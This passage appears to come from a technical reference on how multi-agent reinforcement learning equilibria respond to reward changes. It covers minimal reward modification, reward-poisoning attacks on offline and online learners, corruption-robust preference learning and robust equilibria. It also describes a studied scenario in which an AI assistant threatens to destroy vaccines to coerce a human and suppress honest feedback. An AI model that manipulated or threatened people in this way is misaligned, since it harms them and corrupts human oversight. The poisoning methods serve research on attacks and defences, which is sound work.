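In logit response dynamics, one agent at a time redraws its action, with logit probabilities given the other's current action. Every joint action keeps occurring, so over a long enough run each takes up a fixed share of the time. Candogan and colleagues show that these shares vary smoothly with the payoffs. If the maximum pairwise difference between two games is ρ, the long-run share of any joint action differs between them by at most

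(eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), with x = 2λρ(h − 1).

This is at most λρ(h − 1). The bound holds for any two finite one-shot games, whether or not they are close to a potential game.

In the derivation, a payoff change multiplies or divides each switching probability by at most e^(2λρ). A formula from Markov chain theory gives the long-run share of a joint action as a sum of products of h − 1 switching probabilities, divided by the total of these sums over all joint actions. Each product, and therefore each sum, changes by a factor of at most eˣ.

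A smooth long-run average is compatible with the jumps between equilibria described above because the agents may take an extremely long time to reach that average. The table again uses the coordination game with a bonus of 0.1 for agent 2's second action. The last column gives the expected number of updates until agents that start by both playing the first action both play the second.

| Precision λ | Long-run share of matching on the second action, no bonus | The same, with bonus | Updates to get there, with bonus |
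|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 230 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 230 million |

At λ = 20, the agents match on the second action 88% of the time in the long-run average, but in any realistic run, agents that start on the first action will stay there. The bound is also loose here. At λ = 10, it allows a change of almost 1, while the actual change is 0.23.

Candogan and colleagues note that the bound on the shares becomes useless as λ grows without limit. They still show that in a near-potential game, the joint actions that keep a positive long-run share are 4ρh-equilibria.

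### Fictitious play in near-potential games

For fictitious play, the relevant constant is the number of agents M, which is usually far smaller than h. Suppose that after T rounds the observed action frequencies are not an ε-equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues show that the next round then raises the potential function of the nearby potential game by at least

(ε − Mρ)/(T + 1),

up to a term of order 1/T². The potential function is bounded and the sum of 1/(T + 1) is not, so this can't continue forever for any ε above Mρ. The frequencies must keep returning to approximate equilibria with ε close to Mρ. They may leave in between, but in the limit the potential doesn't fall below its lowest value among the Mρ-equilibria.

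This guarantee is weak when a game has a bad equilibrium. In the unchanged coordination game, ρ is 0, but the agents match only half the time in the equilibrium where both randomise. The guarantee therefore allows any frequencies of play under which the agents match at least half the time. Candogan and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in games with finitely many equilibria, the frequencies end up near an equilibrium if ρ is below a threshold that depends on the game's payoffs.

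### Updates that draw agents together

*Robustness of Dynamics in Games* (Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues, 2023) studies the learning rule itself, treating one round of learning as a map from the agents' current actions to their next ones. It compares this map with a contraction, which shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor L below 1 and so has a single resting point.

Let a be the most by which a reward change alters the next actions from any given starting point, and let b be the most by which the original map differs from the contraction. If e is the current distance between the learners and a path that follows the contraction, the distance after one more round is at most a + b + Le. The distance therefore eventually falls to at most

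(a + b)/(1 − L),

by the same reasoning that gave δ/(1−γ) for values. Since the contraction's own path ends at its resting point, the learners end up within this distance of it.

A constant map is a contraction with L = 0, so every bounded learning rule has some finite b. The theorem is therefore informative only if b is small. The constant a measures a change in actions, not rewards, so a tiny reward change can make it large when actions are nearly tied.

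Arefizadeh and colleagues apply the theorem to a market with two firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 400 minus the total output. The firms' costs per unit are 200 and 100. A firm's best response to the other's output q is (400 − cost − q)/2. This gives L = ½ and b = 0 if both firms best-respond in every round, so the outputs settle within 2a of the old equilibrium.

Suppose firm 2 starts receiving a subsidy of 30 per unit. Its best response to any given output of firm 1 rises by 15, so a = 15 and the bound is 30. Firm 2's equilibrium output rises from 133.3 to 153.3 and firm 1's falls from 33.3 to 23.3, so the equilibrium moves a distance of 22.4. Firm 1's profit falls from 1,111 to 544.

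Arefizadeh and colleagues also simulated the market with an extra reward term for each firm. The outputs ended inside the predicted circle from all eight starting points. This is a weak test because the extra term has zero slope at the old equilibrium, so that point is still an equilibrium.

Convergence in such a market depends on the number of firms and the step size. If a third firm joins and all three best-respond at once, the gap between total output and its equilibrium level no longer shrinks, and the firms' outputs can oscillate indefinitely. If each firm moves only halfway to its best response, the outputs converge again.

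### Regret in near-team games

Guo and colleagues extend potential-based guarantees to Markov games. They analyse two algorithms and measure Nash regret, the most any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over T updates. If this average is at most ε, at least one of the joint policies from those updates is an ε-equilibrium.

The first algorithm is projected gradient ascent, which agents can run independently. In each state, an agent adds η times its Q-values to its action probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid probability distribution. The second is sequential maximum improvement, in which each agent computes a logit response in every state. The algorithm updates only the agent-state pair with the largest improvement, so the agents need a coordinator.

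For projected gradient ascent with N agents, the regret is at most a constant times

(C/T + N²α)^(1/4) or (C/T + N²α)^(1/2),

depending on the step size. C is the most by which the potential function can vary, and α is the game's distance from a potential game. The constants grow as (1−γ)^(−9/4) and (1−γ)^(−3) respectively. The bound for sequential maximum improvement has a similar form, with α in place of N²α.

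More training shrinks the C/T term but not the term in α. In a near-team game with private terms of size at most κ, the shorter derivation given earlier implies α ≤ 2κ/(1−γ), so the remaining regret grows with a root of κ. When it is the fourth root, halving the remaining regret requires private terms one sixteenth as large.

The constants make these guarantees almost useless in practice. With two agents, two actions each, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, neither agent can gain more than 10 by deviating. Even after unlimited training and under the most favourable assumptions, the better of the two bounds for projected gradient ascent falls below 10 only if α is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which would require private terms around a billionth of the common reward. By contrast, a policy that maximises the potential function is an α-equilibrium, with no such constant.

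Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be loose, and regret in their simulations was far lower than the bounds. Etesami gives a sharper bound, with only a single added term α, for games whose potential function is the discounted sum of some reward. Near-team games seem to qualify, because their potential function is the discounted sum of the common reward.

Etesami also assumes that agents have much less information than exact Q-values, since each sees only the state and its own realised costs. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the part of the regret that training can remove shrinks as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as much training. If they update after every step without resets, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as much training.

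### The voting experiment

Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on a larger version of their voting game, with 16 players and γ = 0.99. As before, the players share a reward if at least half approve the project. Each player also prefers to vote in line with the current excitement and receives a small penalty for approving. Excitement is high in the next round if enough players approve in this one.

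Under both algorithms, almost all players learned to approve when excitement was high, and at least half learned to approve when it was low. The high-state result is weak evidence of coordination, because approving gives 15 of the 16 players a net private gain in that round whatever the others do. The low state is a better test because approving there gives every player a net private loss, so players can benefit only through the common reward and future rewards.

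Projected gradient ascent converged faster than sequential maximum improvement in this game but more slowly in a congestion game with eight players. Convergence here means approaching the policies at the end of the same run, which doesn't show that those policies were an equilibrium. Each episode lasted only 20 steps, which at γ = 0.99 carry about 18% of the total discount weight of an infinite episode.

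The agents learned their voting policies under a single setting of the private rewards, with the perturbation parameter at 0.1. The experiment shows that agents with somewhat different rewards can learn to work together, but not how their policies change as the differences grow.

### Peer incentives when rewards drift

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, changed the rewards during training. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Agents that each maximise their own reward learn to defect. Under peer incentivisation, agents can also reward or penalise one another, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

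Altmann and colleagues distinguish between multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, adding a constant, and letting the multiplier drift over time. None of these changes the order of the payoffs, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners that normalise their rewards are unaffected by these changes but keep defecting.

An incentive of a fixed size can stop working when rewards are scaled. Here an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so an incentive of 1.5 for cooperating is enough. If all other rewards double but the incentive stays at 1.5, the gain from defecting rises to 2 and the incentive is too small. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the gain from defecting, although Altmann and colleagues note that the incentives may still need retuning in practice.

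In the drift experiment, the multiplier was 0.001 times the training epoch number. The experiment compared ordinary learners with two earlier incentive methods, LIO and MATE. Agents using LIO, described above, learn what rewards to give one another, while agents using MATE exchange tokens of a fixed size. Both methods sustained cooperation when rewards stayed fixed, but cooperation declined under drift.

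The paper's own method, DRIVE, does not fix the size of the rewards that agents exchange. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends a request to its partner. The partner replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the first agent's current reward. This difference is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the partner's. If a lone defector gets 0 and its partner's average is −3, the difference is −3, which swaps their rewards, so defecting no longer benefits the defector. When all rewards double, the difference doubles too. In the drift experiment, DRIVE kept the agents' total reward high.

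The printed formula has its signs reversed, since it would raise the defector's reward to 3 rather than lower it to −3. The swap also assumes that the partner's recent average is already −3. If the agents have been cooperating, that average is −1, and a first defection earns the defector −1, the same as for cooperating.

These experiments changed both agents' rewards together, but changing only agent 2's rewards could have quite different effects. With a fixed incentive of 1.5, doubling only agent 2's rewards makes agent 2 defect, while cooperating is still worthwhile for agent 1. Agent 1's reward from the environment drops from −1 to −3.

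DRIVE could fail in this case too, because it compares the two agents' rewards directly. When both cooperate, agent 2 now gets −2 and agent 1 gets −1, so agent 1 appears better off. If both send requests, the transfers reduce agent 1's reward to −3. Agent 1 would get −2 by defecting once, so it now has a reason to stop cooperating.

### How to test the effect of one agent's reward

A direct experiment would change only agent 2's reward and measure the effect on agent 1. The experimenter could train a pair of agents until their policies stop changing, copy the pair, and alter agent 2's reward in one copy. Both copies would then continue training with the same settings and random seeds. The unaltered copy would show how much the policies would have changed anyway, which matters when learners drift or cycle. A third copy, with the altered reward and a new period of exploration, would show whether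 the agents reach different policies when they explore again.

The experimenter would mainly measure agent 1's value under its unchanged reward function and the total variation distance, over a fixed set of states, between its policies in the copies. To estimate the gain from deviating, the experimenter could freeze one agent and train a new best response to it. Repeating the test with reward changes of several sizes would reveal thresholds. Potential-based shaping would be a useful control because it can alter rewards by just as much without changing incentives, so any effect it had would come from the learning process.

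Such a test needs many independently trained pairs. Suppose a reward change raises the share of pairs that settle on a particular convention from 50% to 73%, the same size as the long-run shift in the coordination game at λ = 10. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 70 pairs with the change and 70 without it.

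## The smallest reward change that produces a chosen outcome

Testing reward changes of several sizes shows roughly where the agents' behaviour switches. If we know the game, we can instead calculate the smallest change that makes a chosen joint policy an equilibrium. If we want to avoid that policy, the size of that change measures how fragile the present outcome is.

### The optimisation problem

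Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, solve this problem for zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. A designer picks a target policy for each agent and looks for the smallest reward change that makes these policies the only equilibrium, since the agents might otherwise settle on a different one. The designer can also require agent 1's equilibrium value to lie in a given range, and every reward to lie between −b and b. Any convex function can measure the size of the change, such as the sum of all absolute changes or the sup norm.

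In a one-shot zero-sum game, the target is the only equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold:

- Against the other agent's target policy, all the actions that an agent uses earn it the same.
- Every action that it doesn't use earns it strictly less.
- The matrix [ R −1 ; 1 0 ] is invertible, where R contains the payoffs for the actions in use, and −1 and 1 stand for a column and a row of such entries.

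The payoff conditions make the target an equilibrium, and invertibility rules out other mixtures of the same actions. Since only square matrices are invertible, both agents must use the same number of actions. For example, no zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium in which one agent always plays the same action and the other mixes two. The designer can reach any target that meets this requirement, as long as the required range for the value includes a number strictly between −b and b.

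Invertibility is hard to handle in an optimisation problem, so Wu and colleagues leave it out at first. They require unused actions to be worse than used ones by at least a small margin ι. The remaining conditions are linear in the rewards, so minimising the sum of absolute reward changes is a linear program. They then add to the solution a small random multiple of a game resembling rock-paper-scissors that has the target as its only equilibrium, which makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. To leave room for this addition, the linear program keeps all rewards a small distance λ inside their limits.

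In a Markov game, the same conditions apply in every state and at every step, with Q-values in place of payoffs. The program stays linear because the target policies are fixed. With probability 1, the method makes the target the only equilibrium. The size of the reward change approaches the minimum as ι and λ shrink.

Wu and colleagues remark that if the value has no required range and the size of the reward change is summed over states and steps, the designer can solve one small problem per state, working back from the last step. This produces the target, but not always with the smallest change. Suppose that in each of three states an agent prefers stopping to continuing by 1, and continuing always leads to the same final state. Working backwards leaves the final state's rewards unchanged and changes rewards by 1 in each of the three earlier states, for a total of 3. Raising the final reward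 by 1 would have been enough (a calculation made for this reference, leaving out the margin ι).

Some of their examples need surprisingly small changes. In a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the players use two actions a third of the time each and the other three a ninth each. Changing two payoffs, from 1 to 3 and from −1 to −3, makes all five actions equally likely. In a small version of Morra, a finger-guessing game, one player loses 1/12 per round on average. The smallest change that makes the game fair without altering the equilibrium policies adjusts the payoffs by a total of 0.327, slightly less than the 0.333 total from adding 1/12 to each of the four payoffs (totals calculated for this reference).

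The smallest reward change also depends on how its size is measured. If only changes to rewards that the agents actually receive count, the measured change needed to move them to a fixed pair of actions can be zero in the long run. The designer leaves the reward for the target pair alone and lowers the reward for every deviation, so the agents never receive the altered rewards once they have settled on that pair.

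### Changing only agent 2's payoffs

In a zero-sum game, any change in one agent's rewards also changes the other's. Wu and colleagues leave general-sum games to future work. The following example, calculated for this reference, changes only agent 2's payoffs. A bus (agent 1) and a ferry (agent 2) each run early or late. Each cell lists the bus's payoff, then the ferry's.

| | Ferry early | Ferry late |
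|---|---|---|
| Bus early | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Bus late | 2, 2 | 2, 1.6 |

The ferry gets more reward from running early whatever the bus does, and the bus gets more reward from running at the same time as the ferry, so the only equilibrium is for both to run early. The next table gives the smallest δ that produces each of several target outcomes. In the last column, δ has to be slightly larger than the figure shown, unless that figure is 0.

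| Target | To make it an equilibrium | To make it the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both early | 0 | 0 |
| Both late | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bus early half the time, ferry early two thirds of the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bus early, ferry late | impossible | impossible |

When the bus is late, the ferry's payoff for running early is only 0.4 higher than its payoff for running late. Lowering the early payoff by 0.2 and raising the late payoff by 0.2 makes them equal, so both running late becomes an equilibrium. But both running early remains an equilibrium, and agents already there have no reason to leave it. To remove it, the change must reverse the ferry's preference of 2 for running early when the bus is early, which takes a δ just above 1.

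If the bus's payoffs could change as well, a δ just above 0.5 would make both running late the only equilibrium, because the bus gains only 1 by running early when the ferry is early. Changing only the ferry's payoffs cannot make the bus run early when the ferry is late, because the bus would still earn 0 instead of 2. Because the bus's payoffs stay fixed, the ferry must also be early exactly two thirds of the time in any equilibrium where the bus randomises.

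In a discounted Markov game, the earlier bound on the gain from deviating means that δ must be at least g(1−γ)/2, where g is the value agent 2 would lose under the old rewards by switching to the target policy. For robot 2 in the warehouse, this minimum is the 0.26 given earlier. A change of that size is enough if it lowers robot 2's reward for going round while robot 1 has the aisle, and raises its rewards for squeezing past and for the detour that follows. Lowering only the reward for going round would require a change of more than 1, so a designer who considered only that change would overestimate how secure robot 1's position is (a calculation made for this reference).

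### Corrupted training rewards

Agents often learn from recorded play, where errors or tampering in the rewards have the same effect as changing the reward function. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) ask how much someone would have to alter the recorded rewards to make a target action dominant for every agent, meaning best whatever the others do.

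The smallest reward change that produces a chosen outcome depends on quantities called dominance gaps. For each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, the gap is the amount by which the target action falls short of beating its best alternative by a required margin. The margin has to be wider if the agents allow for uncertainty in their estimates, as many modern methods do. In a one-step game, the minimum total change is at least the sum of the gaps (with a small correction) times the smallest number of records for any joint action, and at most the same sum times the largest number. Changing the outcome therefore takes a larger total change when there is more data, and a smaller one when the agents only narrowly prefer other actions to the target.

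Treating each agent as a separate learner overestimates the smallest reward change needed to produce the target outcome. In one of the paper's examples, each agent has two actions, and the target is for both to use the first.

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1: second action | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's first action earns it at least 1 more than its second, whatever the other agent does, so the rewards don't need to change. But someone who looks only at agent 1's actions and rewards sees 3 or 1 for the first action and 2 or 0 for the second. Suppose agent 2 used its second action in 90% of the records where agent 1 used its first, and its first action in 90% of the others. Agent 1's average reward would then be 1.2 for its first action and 1.8 for its second (calculated for this reference), so the rewards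 would seem to need changing even though the target is already dominant.

Dominance is hard to achieve with many agents because it requires a gap for each agent under every combination of the others' actions. With two actions per agent, there are 4 gaps for two agents and 5,120 for ten. An equilibrium requires only that each agent's target action is best when the others play theirs, which is 10 comparisons for ten agents (counts calculated for this reference). Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the size of the reward change needed for dominance grows exponentially with the number of agents.

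*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, drops the dominance requirement for two-player zero-sum games. Unlike the earlier paper, it also doesn't require the data to include every joint action. It shows that in a one-shot zero-sum game, a pair of fixed actions is the only equilibrium exactly when each agent would lose by deviating from it. Equilibria in such games are interchangeable, so any other equilibrium policy for agent 1 would also be a best response to agent 2's target action, and agent 1 would lose nothing by switching to it. This result doesn't extend to general-sum games, as the bus and ferry example shows. At δ = 0.3, each would lose by deviating from running late, but both running early is still an equilibrium.

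### When bounded changes can't succeed cheaply

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider someone who alters rewards while the agents are learning. They call a method of altering rewards efficient if the total size of the alterations grows more slowly than the number of steps. If altered rewards can take any value, an efficient method always exists, because penalties for deviating from the target behavior add nothing to this total once the agents have stopped deviating. However, extreme penalties are easy to detect. Liu and Lai prove that if the altered average rewards must stay in the original range from 0 to 1, then for some games and targets, no method based only on the current step, state and actions is efficient.

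Their example has two agents with equal rewards and two steps, and the target is for both to defect throughout. If both defect in the first step, they get 0.2 each and have a 90% chance of reaching a state where defecting together gives each 0.1, and a 10% chance of reaching one where it gives each 0.9. If either cooperates in the first step, these chances are reversed. Following the target gives each agent an expected total of 0.38. An agent that cooperates once and then defects can expect 0.82 from the second step alone, so it does better even if the alteration cuts its first reward to 0 (totals calculated for this reference). Since penalties within the allowed range can't offset the benefit of reaching the better state, the only way to reach the target is to keep altering rewards that the agents receive while following it. The total alteration therefore grows in proportion to the number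 of steps.

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which reward changes alone are efficient. In every state, the target's reward must be high enough that an allowed penalty can outweigh any later gain from deviating. If the penalties make each deviation worse by a margin of η, the bound on the total reward change is proportional to the agents' regret divided by η.

Their measure of cost differs from δ. A permanent change in a reward function has a fixed size, but its total cost by their measure keeps growing as long as the agents receive the changed rewards.

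### Learning from partly corrupted preferences

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study how well a learning method can do when part of its data is wrong, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. The data consist of m samples, each a pair of recorded runs with labels showing which run is preferred for each agent. An adversary may replace a share ε of these samples with anything, so only the number of wrong samples is limited.

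The method first estimates each agent's reward function with a technique designed to withstand corrupted samples. For each joint policy, it then makes an optimistic estimate of what each agent could earn by deviating alone and a pessimistic estimate of what that agent earns by following the policy. It sums the differences between these estimates over all agents and chooses the joint policy with the smallest sum. With high probability, this sum is an upper bound on the Nash gap, which is the total of what each agent could gain by deviating alone.

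The guarantee depends on which situations the data cover. Under uniform coverage, the data vary in every direction that matters for rewards and transitions, and the part of the bound due to corruption is nearly proportional to ε. Under unilateral coverage, the data need to cover only one equilibrium and the deviations from it by a single agent. This assumption is more realistic, but that part of the bound grows with √ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% cuts it to about a quarter under uniform coverage, but only halves it under unilateral coverage. Another term in the bound shrinks as 1/√m in both cases.

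Both methods are impractical because they have to evaluate every joint policy. Nika and colleagues therefore give a third method that looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. It needs only unilateral coverage, and its bound also grows with √ε. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. All the results assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

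The bound for uniform coverage also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper's summary table omits this factor. For ten steps, the factor is more than 22,000 (calculated for this reference), so the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales with ε than for predicting the size of the error.

A small Nash gap doesn't protect agent 1 from near-ties either. In the earlier game where agent 2 prefers Left to Right by 0.01, the action pair (Down, Right) has a Nash gap of 0.01. A method that guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 could still choose that pair, and agent 1 would get 0 instead of 1.

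### Incentives to influence another agent's reward

Near-ties of this kind can also give agent 1 a reason to influence agent 2's reward. Suppose agent 2 now prefers Right by 0.01. Raising its payoff for Left and lowering its payoff for Right by slightly more than 0.005 each would make it choose Left again, and agent 1 would gain 1 (a calculation made for this reference).

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, argue that when agents learn their rewards from people, incentives to manipulate those people arise. The reward agent 2 learns depends on a person's feedback, and agent 2's behaviour affects agent 1, so agent 1 may benefit from manipulating that person.

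They illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant that share a reward function. The teams produce two types of vaccine, and a team's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers produced and θ, between 0 and 1, is that person's preference for the first type. The assistants don't know θ. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the person on the other team complies. That person does best to give in, so the other assistant gets no honest feedback to learn from.

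If the first team's person prefers the first type and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, making 90 of that type is worth 67.5 on average to the first team, compared with 50 for making both types (calculated for this reference). The threat helps the first team because it removes an honest answer that might have led to the compromise.

Ward and colleagues propose a "shared value prior", an assumption built into the assistants that people want similar things. In the example, the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If they prefer different types, their values lie on either side of 1/2, each less than 1/18 from it. Each person then values 90 vaccines of their preferred type at less than 90 × (1/2 + 1/18) = 50, so both teams do better with 50 of each type. The other person's honest answer now helps the first assistant work out what its own team wants, so it does better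 to listen than to make threats.

This removes the incentive only while the assistant has something to learn. Ward and colleagues point out that the answer becomes less valuable as the assistant becomes more certain of its reward, and that influencing the other team may be worth more than any information. The assumption may also be false, which could cause coordination failures, or an assistant might interrogate the other person for more information. The example shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often learning agents would discover this strategy, because the ability to make a binding threat is built into the game.

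## Choosing policies when other agents' rewards are uncertain

An agent that can't influence another agent's reward function can still choose a policy that allows for not knowing it. Agent 1 may be unsure of its own rewards, of agent 2's rewards, or simply of how agent 2 will act. An error in agent 1's own rewards changes what its policies are worth even if agent 2 behaves exactly as expected, whereas an error about agent 2's rewards matters only through agent 2's behaviour. A remedy for one of these problems may therefore do nothing for another. (Calculations in this section without a named source were made for this reference.)

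### Uncertainty about one's own reward

Suppose each agent knows only that its reward function lies in some set around an estimate. In a robust Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy maximizes the agent's worst-case value over its own set, given the other agents' policies. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove that such an equilibrium exists in games with a fixed number of steps if the sets are convex and bounded, don't depend on the policies, and let the errors in each state vary independently of those in other states. They credit Aghassi and Bertsimas with introducing robust one-shot games in 2006, and cite Kardeş and colleagues (2011) among those who extended the idea to Markov games.

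Their main result turns the worst case into a penalty. In a one-shot game, agent 1's worst-case payoff is

u₁(π₁, π₂) − P(π₁, π₂),

where u₁ is its estimated payoff and P is the largest expected loss that any error in the set can cause under these policies. A robust Nash equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a regularised game, and algorithms for regularised games can find it.

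For example, under the sup norm, every reward may be wrong by up to δ. The worst error lowers all of them by δ, so P = δ for every pair of policies. This constant shift leaves the equilibria unchanged, so an agent that allows for such errors has no reason to act differently.

Other sets do change behaviour. Suppose the squares of the errors add up to at most α². The penalty is then

P = α |π₁| |π₂|,

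where |π| is the square root of the sum of squared action probabilities. It is 1 for an agent that always picks the same action and smaller for one that randomises, since a large error in one reward does less damage to an agent that uses several actions. If agent 2 never randomises and agent 1's estimates favour one of two actions by 0.1, agent 1 always picks that action for α up to 0.1, but picks it only 69% of the time at α = 0.2.

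McMahan and colleagues also interpret entropy regularisation as robustness over an uncertainty set that depends on the agent's own policy. The set they print has the wrong sign, because its worst case would penalise randomising. If the sign is corrected and a constant is subtracted to keep the estimate in the set, the rewards of frequently used actions can fall furthest, provided no action's probability is too close to zero.

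Reward uncertainty can make a game harder to solve. One-step zero-sum games are ordinarily easy, but McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust equilibrium of one can be PPAD-hard, meaning as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. This is because the agents guard against different errors. If agent 1 allows for losses w₁ and agent 2 for losses w₂, they act as if their payoffs were r − w₁ and −r − w₂, which no longer add up to zero. The problem becomes easy again if each agent's penalty splits into two strongly convex parts, one that depends on its own policy and one on its opponent's. Entropy penalties split this way, but the product α|π₁||π₂| doesn't.

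A robust Nash equilibrium does not protect agent 1 from a change in agent 2's reward, because agent 1 takes agent 2's policy as given. In the game where agent 2 prefers Left to Right by 0.01, suppose agent 1 knows its own rewards exactly and agent 2 allows for errors of up to 0.02 in its own. Both of agent 2's actions lose 0.02 in the worst case, so Up and Left is still the robust equilibrium. If agent 2's reward for Right then rises by 0.02, agent 2 switches to Right and agent 1's payoff drops to −1.

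### Guarding against the other agent's policy

Agent 1 can instead allow for errors in its forecast of agent 2's behaviour, whatever causes them. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define a strategically robust equilibrium as a set of policies in which each agent maximises

the minimum of u₁(π₁, q) over all q within distance ε of π₂,

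written here for agent 1. The ball of policies q is centred on what agent 2 actually plays in equilibrium. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. When the ball contains every policy, agent 1 plays its security strategy, which has the best worst case against any behaviour.

The distance can treat some actions as more alike than others, such as two similar speeds. If all actions are equally different, it reduces to total variation distance. Lanzetti and colleagues avoid the Kullback–Leibler divergence because a ball defined by it excludes actions that agent 2 never uses in equilibrium. This matters when rewards change, because agent 2 may start using one of those actions.

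In one of their examples, a self-driving car approaches a family at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Once ε reaches 0.03, an equilibrium in which the car slows down and the family waits replaces this one. It is the only equilibrium when ε is between 0.11 and 0.65. For larger ε, the car stops and the family still waits. So although the method protects an agent's payoff, the agent's equilibrium policy can still change abruptly as ε changes.

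Guarding can also raise payoffs. In the inspection game, a worker chooses to work or shirk, and a principal chooses whether to inspect. Each cell lists the worker's payoff first, then the principal's.

| | Principal inspects | Principal doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the principal inspects half the time, which gives the worker a payoff of 5 and the principal −2.5. If each guards against the other's probability shifting by up to ε < 0.5, both probabilities fall to 0.5 − ε. The worker guards against more inspections than it expects, so fewer inspections deter it. Likewise, the principal guards against more shirking than it expects, so it inspects at a lower rate of shirking. At ε = 0.1, the payoffs rise to 5.4 and −1.4. Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination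 via robustification" and find it in several games, but they don't prove that it occurs in general. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are the same for every ε.

### Choosing the size of the ball

A natural choice for ε is a bound on how far agent 2's policy can move. If agent 2 uses the logit response and agent 1's policy is fixed, ε can be the earlier bound of λδ/(2(1−γ)). If agent 1 also keeps adapting, ε must bound how far the whole equilibrium can move.

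Lanzetti and colleagues define the concept for one-shot games, but agent 1 can apply it state by state in a Markov game. For a given policy π₂, its guaranteed values satisfy

V(s) = max over π₁ of min over q of E[ r₁(s, a₁, a₂) + γV(s′) ],

where q, the distribution of agent 2's action, lies within ε of π₂ in state s. The discount factor makes repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Suppose robot 2 in the warehouse normally goes round. Against a ball of size ε = 0.05, robot 1 should keep using the aisle, which still guarantees it 28.6. That guarantee falls to 20 at ε = 0.5. For larger ε, robot 1 should go round, which earns 20 whatever robot 2 does. Robot 2's best response is then to take the aisle, so robot 1 gives up the better equilibrium by guarding against a large shift.

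If agent 2 plays a best response and is near a tie, there is no useful bound on how far its policy can move, so the only ball around its old policy that is sure to contain the new one is the largest. A limit δ on the change in its rewards can still rule out some policies. For a fixed policy of agent 1, agent 2's new best response has a value at most 2δ/(1−γ) below that of its old one under its old rewards. Agent 1 therefore needs to guard only against policies that meet this condition, however far they are from the old one.

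### Uncertainty about the next state

Recent work on distributionally robust Markov games applies the worst-case idea to transition probabilities. Each agent maximises its worst-case value over a set of possible transition rules. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, note that a zero-sum game then has to be treated as general-sum, because the transitions that are worst for one agent are generally not the worst for the other. They report that Kardeş and colleagues proved that stationary equilibria exist for discounted rewards. For average rewards, Roch and Wang give a game that has no stationary equilibrium, and prove that one exists if, for example, every state can be reached from every other under all policies and all transition rules in the set.

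These equilibria also take the other agents' policies as given, but agent 1 could treat agent 2 as part of its environment. If agent 2's policy changes by at most d and its influence on the next state is I, then agent 1's next-state probabilities change by at most I × d in total variation distance, which gives the size of the uncertainty set. Agent 1 would have to allow separately for changes in its expected immediate reward, because that reward also depends on agent 2's action.

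Learning such a policy from experience is difficult if a reward change leads agent 2 to do something new. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns by interacting with the unperturbed game. In the paper's experiments, it coped better with shifted transitions than a non-robust version did. The algorithm requires that the worst case lead only to states that the original transitions can reach, because agents can't learn about states they never visit. For example, if agent 2 has never pressed a certain button, agent 1 has no data on what happens afterwards.

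### Leading a follower whose payoffs are uncertain

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it before responding. The standard solution assumes that the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader's policy under these assumptions often leaves the follower indifferent between responses, so even a tiny error about the follower's payoffs can change which response it chooses.

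The inspection game shows the risk. If the principal commits to inspecting half the time, the worker is indifferent between working and shirking and is assumed to work, so the principal gets 2.5. But if shirking is worth even slightly more to the worker than the principal thought, the worker shirks and the principal gets −7.5.

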